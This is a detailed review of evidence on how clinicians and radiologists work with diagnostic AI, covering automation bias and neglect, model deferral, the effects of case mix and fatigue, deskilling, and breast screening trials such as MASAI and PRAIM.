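Martin used readings of 15 findings by all 227 radiologists. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation more accurate without AI gained 0.69 percentage points less from it on average. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more on average. These differences are small, but about as large as the average gain.

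The link with calibration is tentative. It appeared only when the analysis also included accuracy, and it was not statistically significant under another common measure of calibration or in two of the three versions of the experiment when analyzed separately. The measure that did show the link is crude because it compares averages. A radiologist could be 85% accurate and 85% confident overall while being most confident on the cases they misread. Martin did not preregister the analysis and is a co-author of the earlier work whose findings it supports.

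### Overconfidence and effort in a fact-checking experiment

People can also underuse an AI because they think too highly of their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with members of the public, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and in some conditions they saw a probability from GPT-4o. The results were:

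| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than leaving them all to either one. When the AI handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for each of the rest made almost no difference.

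Fitting the formula from the radiology experiment to these participants gives b = 0.8 and d = 1.6, which means that participants gave the AI's evidence close to its proper weight but gave their own far too much. Of the statements they had rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

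The radiologists made a different mistake. They gave their own judgment close to its proper weight but gave the AI's prediction too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. They haven't tested this explanation, and the two experiments also differed in task, AI and estimation method. In training, a warning about overconfidence might help the fact-checkers, but the radiologists would need to learn what the AI's prediction adds.

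The AI also made the fact-checkers work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%. Working less did surprisingly little harm to their own judgment. The clearest loss was on statements the AI rated as probably false, where the share they would have judged correctly by themselves fell by 2.7 percentage points. The radiologists spent slightly more time with the AI than without it, so reduced effort probably doesn't explain their results.

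In the same study, a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. As a rough estimate, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right on 83.0% when making every decision with its help, which is worse than the AI alone. The best division would leave people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7% accuracy. Deferral would then be slightly better than full automation, but hardly worth the effort unless errors were very serious.

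### Evidence that clinicians trust AI too much

Several experiments seem to contradict all this by showing that clinicians follow AI when it is wrong. In the best-known one, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an exam looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

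| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is huge, even among very experienced radiologists. But the table compares different mammograms, not the same ones with and without a suggestion, so it doesn't show how well they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers simulated the AI. Ten correct suggestions in a row also gave the radiologists a fairly good reason to trust it.

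*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged for an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Experience seems to protect readers against the AI's false alarms, though nine readers are too few to estimate how much.

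Cancers that the tool misses may be more dangerous, because it gives the reader nothing to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten readers viewed 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. On cancers the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Their eyes also paused slightly less often and more briefly on these images.

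However, the same readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged. The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss false alarms. Alternatively, the tool's scores may have reassured them. The tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a reader worried about a region might have relaxed on seeing a score of 35. The readers may also have become less willing to recall women by the second round, which would explain both changes without any effect of the AI.

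The largest of these studies, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI, though the clinicians were not radiologists. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, and about half of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions. Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary of the paper reports that a standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the clinicians' baseline. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

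### How people can trust an AI too much and too little

A wrong prediction can mislead even a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, which is also the base rate, and the AI wrongly gives 95%. With the weights from the 227-radiologist experiment, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 48%, enough to trigger an unnecessary follow-up. The radiologist still shows automation neglect, because they give the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight.

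If radiologists read less accurately when the AI is wrong, that alone doesn't show automation bias in the strict sense, because a perfectly rational reader would also accept some errors from a usually reliable AI. To show that readers trust the AI too much, a study has to compare what they lose when it is wrong with what they gain when it is right. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues contains signs of both too much trust and too little. Even when the AI showed the correct rating, the radiologists chose a different one about a fifth of the time.

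The balance also varies with the reader and the kind of output. In the BI-RADS and aneurysm experiments, inexperienced readers were easier to mislead. A single suggested category may be more persuasive than a list of probabilities, and readers may search less carefully when the AI has left an image unmarked. In the pulmonary embolism study, some radiologists accepted nearly every flag and others rejected half, although they worked in the same health system and used the same software. Telling all radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would help some and make others worse.

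### Dividing the work instead

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the 227-radiologist experiment, and Eric Topol think hospitals should mostly stop asking radiologists to weigh a model's output against their own reading. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* quotes their argument that merging the two efforts "can lead to issues like automation neglect and automation bias". They propose giving the AI and the radiologist separate responsibilities. Rajpurkar co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI, according to the article.

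Case allocation, in which the AI handles some cases alone, is the version closest to deferral and has the most direct support. In both the radiology and the fact-checking experiments, the best policy was to give many cases to the AI alone, and showing people its prediction on the rest added little or nothing.

The other two versions divide the steps of a case between the AI and the radiologist. In the AI-first version, the AI prepares the case, for example by collecting the relevant clinical history, and the radiologist then interprets the image. The 227-radiologist experiment gives this some indirect support, because clinical history improved accuracy while AI predictions didn't. But those radiologists saw the original notes and test results. An AI summary that left out an important symptom could mislead a radiologist who had no reason to look for it.

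In the doctor-first version, the radiologist reads the image, and the AI then helps with the report and follow-up recommendations. This keeps the AI from influencing the radiologist's first impression, but the AI can't decide easy cases alone.

Rajpurkar and Topol present these as proposals to test. Topol told RSNA that it was "still early for getting a definitive assessment". The two call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. They also want a separate certification process for clinical AI, perhaps run by independent bodies, because judging how a system fits into a hospital's work goes beyond the FDA's usual role.

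*Beyond autonomy* takes the opposite view, that medicine needs AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors, partly because skilled clinicians may give up a correct judgment when the AI disagrees. That risk is serious, but it arises when clinicians see the AI's answer, so it counts at least as much against teammates as against autonomous systems.

A stronger objection is that the proposal doesn't remove the problem. Rajpurkar and Topol would still have radiologists and AI handle some cases together, and on those cases the radiologist would have to weigh the AI's answer as before. The right division may also change as radiologists gain experience, so a hospital would need to keep measuring how they perform with and without the AI. Even with the AI's score hidden, the radiologist would still know that it deferred the case, and knowing this may change how they read it.

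## Do clinicians judge a deferred case as they would without AI?

Clinicians probably don't always judge a deferred case as they would without AI. Replay studies assume that a clinician told that the model has abstained will decide as if there were no model. The two most direct tests of this assumption had different results. When an AI deferred to them, clinicians in one test left more conditions untreated, while members of the public looking at wildlife photographs in the other became more accurate. Deferral may also have slower effects, because it changes which cases clinicians see and how often they work unaided.

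### An experiment with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. It often comes from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have several of these or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

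The 45 cases came from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to settle the diagnosis. An AI scored each patient from 0 to 100 on each of three causes, giving 135 predictions in all. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the AI's scores. The other 134 saw most of the scores, with the rest replaced by the message "the model defers to you". Withholding some predictions and telling the user so is called selective prediction.

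Jabbour and colleagues chose 28 predictions to withhold, and the AI was right on only about 10% of them. The results for these 28 were:

| | Without AI | Wrong AI advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad advice brought unneeded treatment back to about its usual level, but clinicians still left out needed treatments as often as when they saw the advice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

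The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% was. The clinicians also estimated how likely each cause was, and their accuracy in diagnosis was the main outcome the researchers had registered in advance. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI and 62% when the model deferred. False negatives in diagnosis rose from 39% to 46%, but this rise could be due to chance. The increase in false negatives is therefore less certain than the paper's full title suggests.

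The order of the cases is also a problem, because the three patients without AI always came first and no group worked without AI throughout. If clinicians became less thorough towards the end of a 20-minute survey, they would have missed more treatments in the later cases regardless of the AI.

Even so, selective prediction gave the highest overall accuracy. On the other 107 predictions, where the AI was usually right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those in the selective group. Weighting the two sets by size gives roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with selective prediction. A replay that assumed 62% accuracy on the withheld predictions would have given about 79% for selective prediction.

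A real system would do less well, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The model was right on only 10% of those predictions, so deferring to clinicians was clearly worthwhile whether their accuracy was 62% or 55%. A real rejector can't identify errors so precisely. If the model were right on 58% of the cases it deferred, clinicians with 62% accuracy would improve the result, while clinicians with 55% accuracy would make it worse.

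The clinicians were also making treatment decisions on paper, for which they received a $50 gift card. With a real patient, they might take more care or have less time.

### Why deferral might lead to undertreatment

Clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the model found nothing. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this. Before continuing, everyone in the selective group had to tick a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but this doesn't guarantee that they remembered it when judging later patients.

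Their other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure, the clinician may attribute the patient's breathlessness to pneumonia and not look for a second cause. A study could separate the two explanations by comparing patients for whom the AI flagged another cause with patients for whom it flagged none.

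Deferral may affect clinicians less if they have experience with decision support tools. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one in practice, false negatives were 35% without AI and 37% under deferral. Among the 181 who hadn't, false negatives rose from 30% to 43%. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test it for significance. The experienced group was also older and had a larger share of men and physicians. The share of physicians probably doesn't explain the gap, since false negatives rose by about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians were asked only about "a clinical decision support tool", which need not involve AI, and many of those who had used one had done so rarely.

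### An experiment with wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had found a more encouraging effect. They asked 198 people online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which an AI had deferred, though the participants didn't know that. The message beside the photograph varied at random. It could mention the deferral, the AI's prediction, both or neither. Accuracy was as follows, with the right-hand column calculated from the published averages:

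| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.4% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

People were more accurate when told that the AI had deferred, but less accurate when shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people told of the deferral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but the study didn't record how long anyone looked.

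Seeing the AI's prediction without a deferral message lowered accuracy overall. The AI was right on exactly half of these photographs, and people already tended to agree with it on that half, so correct predictions could improve few answers. They raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the AI was right, while incorrect predictions lowered it by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong.

Several differences could explain why deferral helped here and not in the clinical experiment. Each photograph needed one answer, and the AI showed either its whole answer or none of it. The clinicians saw part of an answer, which may have drawn their attention away from the rest. Bondi and colleagues also compared messages within the same session, which avoids the problem of the AI-free cases always coming first. Their main measure was accuracy on a set with about equal numbers of photographs with and without animals.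 If people had only become less willing to report an animal, they would have missed more animals and raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy might not have changed.

By this reasoning, deferring a whole screening mammogram is more like the Serengeti experiment, and deferring one finding on a chest X-ray while showing the other 13 is more like the clinical one. This is only a guess, because neither experiment involved radiologists reading images. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for other data or other levels of expertise, although two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew about the deferral.

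### When the mix of cases changes

If software reports the clearly normal exams by itself, disease becomes more common among the remaining exams. Readers respond to how common disease is, even when nobody tells them.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed this with an unusually realistic experiment. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of a US hospital's screening service, under invented names. Cancer was still present in only about 1% of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half had cancer:

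| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| In the laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The settings differed in more than the cancer rate, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, because no patient depended on the result.

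A Swedish study found a larger change in false alarms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read screening mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, without telling them how many cancers there were. Working in pairs, the radiologists reached a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. The original screening of the same mammograms had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Different radiologists did the original reading and had information that the study readers lacked, so the higher cancer rate may not account for the whole change.

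These readers probably lowered their threshold for recalling a woman when cancer seemed common and raised it when cancer seemed rare. Their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue probably didn't change. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and others in which the cancer rate did not affect the AUC.

Readers of a deferred list might catch cancers they would have missed in ordinary screening, but they might also recall many more healthy women. In the British replay of CoDoC with a single reader, recalling 17 more of every 100 deferred healthy women would have eliminated the gain in specificity. The Swedish readers recalled 31 more of every 100, but half the cases on their list were cancers, a higher share than any realistic deferral system would produce.

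Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show how much can depend on this. They simulated software that reports the lowest-risk mammograms as normal, using 114,229 old exams from one US centre. Cancer was present in 0.76% of them. Two of their thresholds give these results:

| Exams the AI reports as normal | Cancers lost that radiologists had caught | Cancer rate in the remaining exams | Cancers in the remaining exams that radiologists had missed |
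|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 30 | 1.1% | 129 |
| 75% | 141 | 2.2% | 66 |

At the lower threshold, the software does no net harm if radiologists find at least 30 (23%) of the 129 cancers they had missed before, now that they are reading a shorter list with more cancer in it. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an illustration and say the true figure is unknown. At the higher threshold, even finding all 66 missed cancers wouldn't make up for the 141 lost.

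The 23% looks optimistic because the cancer rate rises only from 0.76% to 1.1%. Evans's readers recovered around 60% of the missed cancers when the rate rose from about 1% to 50%. Evans and colleagues also added test cases in the clinic, which raised the rate there from about 0.3% to 1%, and they assumed this change was too small to affect the readers. Radiologists might still look harder because they know the AI kept the exam. Bernstein and colleagues call for a study in which radiologists read with and without the software at several thresholds.

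The effect should be weaker for software that also handles the most suspicious exams. In the German replay, cancer was about as common in the deferred exams as in screening overall.

### Concentration over a session

Psychologists have worried about long searches for rare targets since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Breast screening readers in England showed no such decline in detecting cancer across 200 mammograms, though they called fewer women back for further tests as a session went on.

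Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 3.5% by the 200th mammogram. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the rate rose to 4.7% and then fell again. If a deferral system sends a radiologist single exams half an hour apart, the radiologist may keep recalling women at the higher rate all day. Reading deferred exams in a single session would avoid this, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the reader chooses. However, their readers were working through ordinary screening exams, and 200 difficult ones in a row might be more tiring.

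### Do clinicians lose skill?

The main evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

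The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

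The study was an observational comparison of two periods, with no centres that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the difference. Poland, for example, suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking.

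The fall was also largest in the two centres that had detected the most adenomas beforehand, which could be regression to the mean. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the average number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, because doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would still harm patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

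A Norwegian follow-up supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
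|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The three whose detection rates were lowest before AI was introduced performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The study can't rule out a modest loss, and the inexperienced doctors may have improved with practice over many months, which would hide such a loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI stayed steady after the software was introduced.

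The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may last only while doctors are still using AI. Deferral is closer to the Polish situation, because a clinician works with an AI every day and alone on some cases. But the doctors in both studies examined every patient themselves, whereas a radiologist under deferral would stop seeing easy cases altogether. Neither study shows how that would affect a radiologist's sense of what normal looks like, especially a trainee's.

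### Preserving independent judgement

The best-supported design choice is to hide the model's prediction on a deferred case. Showing it made people less accurate in the Serengeti experiment, and showing uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate in the 227-radiologist experiment. It is less clear whether to tell clinicians that the model has deferred. Telling people helped in the Serengeti experiment, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test hiding the prediction without a message, so their experiment can't show whether the message itself made clinicians do worse.

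When a model defers on only some findings, a hospital could ask the radiologist to judge those before seeing any of the model's scores. If availability bias explains the undertreatment, this should reduce it, but nobody seems to have tried. The hospital could also train radiologists on practice cases that reveal the correct diagnosis afterwards. These would probably teach more than a single comprehension question, which evidently wasn't enough.

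A model can also show an alert only after the radiologist has finished reading, and only if its assessment differs strongly from theirs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that, among 260,739 women, radiologists saw such a "safety net" alert in 2,233 exams and accepted 1,077 of the alerts. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though another reader might also have found some of those cancers. The radiologist's first judgement stays independent in this design, unless knowing that the safety net exists makes radiologists less careful.

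Adding test images with known cancers to the worklist would make cancer seem more common, which should reduce misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested the equivalent in a simulated screening task. In its second experiment, participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, which is too high for real screening, according to the paper. Test images are probably more useful in small numbers, to measure how well each radiologist is reading. Evans and colleagues suggest this use, and their experiment shows that test images can be added without radiologists noticing.

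Hospitals could also send radiologists a random sample of the cases the model would normally handle alone. This would keep them in practice on ordinary exams and provide a continuous check on the model. If the model handles 60% of exams and the hospital sends one in ten of those to radiologists, their share rises from 40% to 46%. It is unknown whether such a small increase would preserve their skills.

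Since nobody can predict these effects well, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues advise hospitals to track radiologists' performance, individually as well as overall, once AI is in use. Hospitals need each radiologist's recall and detection rates from before they began using AI to make that comparison.

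## What happened when screening programmes let a model decide who reads?

Breast screening programmes that let a model decide how many people read each mammogram have generally found more cancers with much less reading. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In nearly all of these studies, though, at least one radiologist still read every exam, usually with access to some of the model's output. The studies are therefore good evidence for using AI in screening, but much weaker evidence for letting it decide cases alone.

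### What double reading leaves to change

Most organised screening programmes in Europe use double reading. In Norway, for example, an exam usually goes to a consensus discussion if one or both radiologists suspect cancer, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A second reader therefore looks at roughly 2,300 mammograms for every extra cancer.

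A model can save some of this work by sending low-risk exams to one reader instead of two, or by replacing one of the two readers on every exam. It can also report low-risk exams as normal with no human reading and defer the rest to radiologists.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each exam to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

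Readers saw the score from the start. For exams scoring 8 or more, they could turn on marks around suspicious regions after finishing their own reading. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of exams, and readers were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. The last three rows of the table come from the two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

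| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

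AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not grown into surrounding tissue. They raise a concern about overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. But the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

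The trial mainly tested whether less reading would lead to more interval cancers, which are those that appear between screening rounds. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result met the limit only narrowly. Because that interval includes an increase, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result when it reports that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

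The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the other 65 would probably have stayed hidden at least until the next screening. Earlier diagnosis may have helped some of these women a great deal, while others may have had treatment they didn't need. Chance could also have put more women with cancer in the AI group. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in that group.

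The difference in sensitivity needs the same caution. Sensitivity here counts only diagnosed cancers, so a tumour that went undiagnosed in the control group didn't lower that group's sensitivity. Finding a similar tumour in the AI group raised that group's sensitivity, even if the tumour was harmless.

### Why MASAI does not isolate deferral

No woman in MASAI had her mammogram read by the AI alone. Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by risk score for the first 80,000 women in the trial:

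| Risk score | Exams | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

If the software had cleared the exams scoring 1 to 7 by itself, it would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of 244 cancers. Those exams may have contained more cancers, because only one reader checked each of them, and that reader knew the score was low.

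Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence readers. As the previous section described, readers recall fewer women when cancer seems rare and more when it seems common, so the researchers hoped that low scores would prevent false alarms and high scores would prevent missed cancers.

In MASAI, the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the scores that readers saw and the marks on the images. No third group had the routing without the scores and marks, so the trial can't separate their effects. Routing alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected, because it removed one reader from about 92% of exams and added none to the rest. The gain probably came from how radiologists used the scores and marks, which makes MASAI mainly a successful trial of assisted reading.

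The gain also grew during the trial. In the first 80,000 women, screening found 20% more cancers in the AI group. Subtracting those women from the final totals leaves about 26,000, among whom screening found roughly 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software. But part of the growth is probably chance, because the control group's rate also fell, from 5.1 to about 4.6, and experience with AI wouldn't explain that.

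All the readings took place at one hospital, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Most of the 16 radiologists were highly experienced. Less experienced readers might miss more when reading alone, or might reject fewer of the AI's false alarms.

### PRAIM and the problem of choice

Germany's PRAIM study used a design closer to deferral. Its software, from Vara, followed the approach that Leibig and colleagues had tried on old exams. It tagged clearly normal exams, issued a warning for clearly suspicious ones and left the rest unmarked. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every exam, including those tagged normal.

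Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer. An exam counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer, and in 59% of that group the other reader worked without AI. The worklist showed which exams were tagged normal before radiologists chose which software to use. Some read the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI viewer lacked features that help with difficult cases. The control group therefore received more than its share of suspicious exams.

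To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely each exam was to end up in the AI group, given its pair of readers and whether it had a normal tag. They gave the most weight to exams that could easily have gone either way. The correction changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
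| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Correcting for the radiologists' choice of software was necessary, but the conclusions depend on that correction being right. If radiologists also chose for another reason, such as a first glance at the image, bias would remain. The researchers tested for leftover bias with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero. The estimate was 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the test can't rule out a bias of several percent. PRAIM supports MASAI's finding of higher detection, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the gain.

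The normal tag may also have made readers less careful. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 exams with a normal tag. In the control group, where no reader used the AI viewer, they found it in 25 of 107,164 such exams. At that rate, the AI group would have had about 36. The counts are small and uncorrected, so the difference could be due to chance or selection. Even if the effect is real, the roughly 16 cancers lost are far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after radiologists accepted safety-net alerts.

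The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower, with 57% less reading. This is the study's most relevant result for deferral, but it was calculated from existing readings, so it can't show how radiologists would read the shorter list.

### Replacing a reader, and other programmes

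ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing a reader with an AI system at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. It included 55,581 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. Two radiologists and the AI read each exam, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result while reading. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the exam went to consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

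This design lets researchers compare different teams on the same women. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The team with the AI recalled 4% fewer women. These results support AI as a second reader, but the trial did not test a rejector, which decides which exams need a radiologist, because the AI read every exam alongside one.

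Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared Danish women screened before and after their programme introduced AI. The software sent exams that were probably normal to a single reader. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the results:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 7.0 | 8.2 |
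| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Share of tumours that were 1 cm or smaller | 36.6% | 44.9% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by a third. Simply changing the threshold can't both reduce false alarms and detect more cancers, so the result is encouraging. But the two groups attended screening at different times, and changes in staff, equipment or the women screened could account for some of the difference. Lauritzen told RSNA that researchers still need to check that overdiagnosis doesn't increase.

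A study in Scotland detected over 10% more cancers with AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. Gerald Lip, who directs breast screening in the north-east of Scotland, favours having AI replace one of the two human readers, but only on normal exams.

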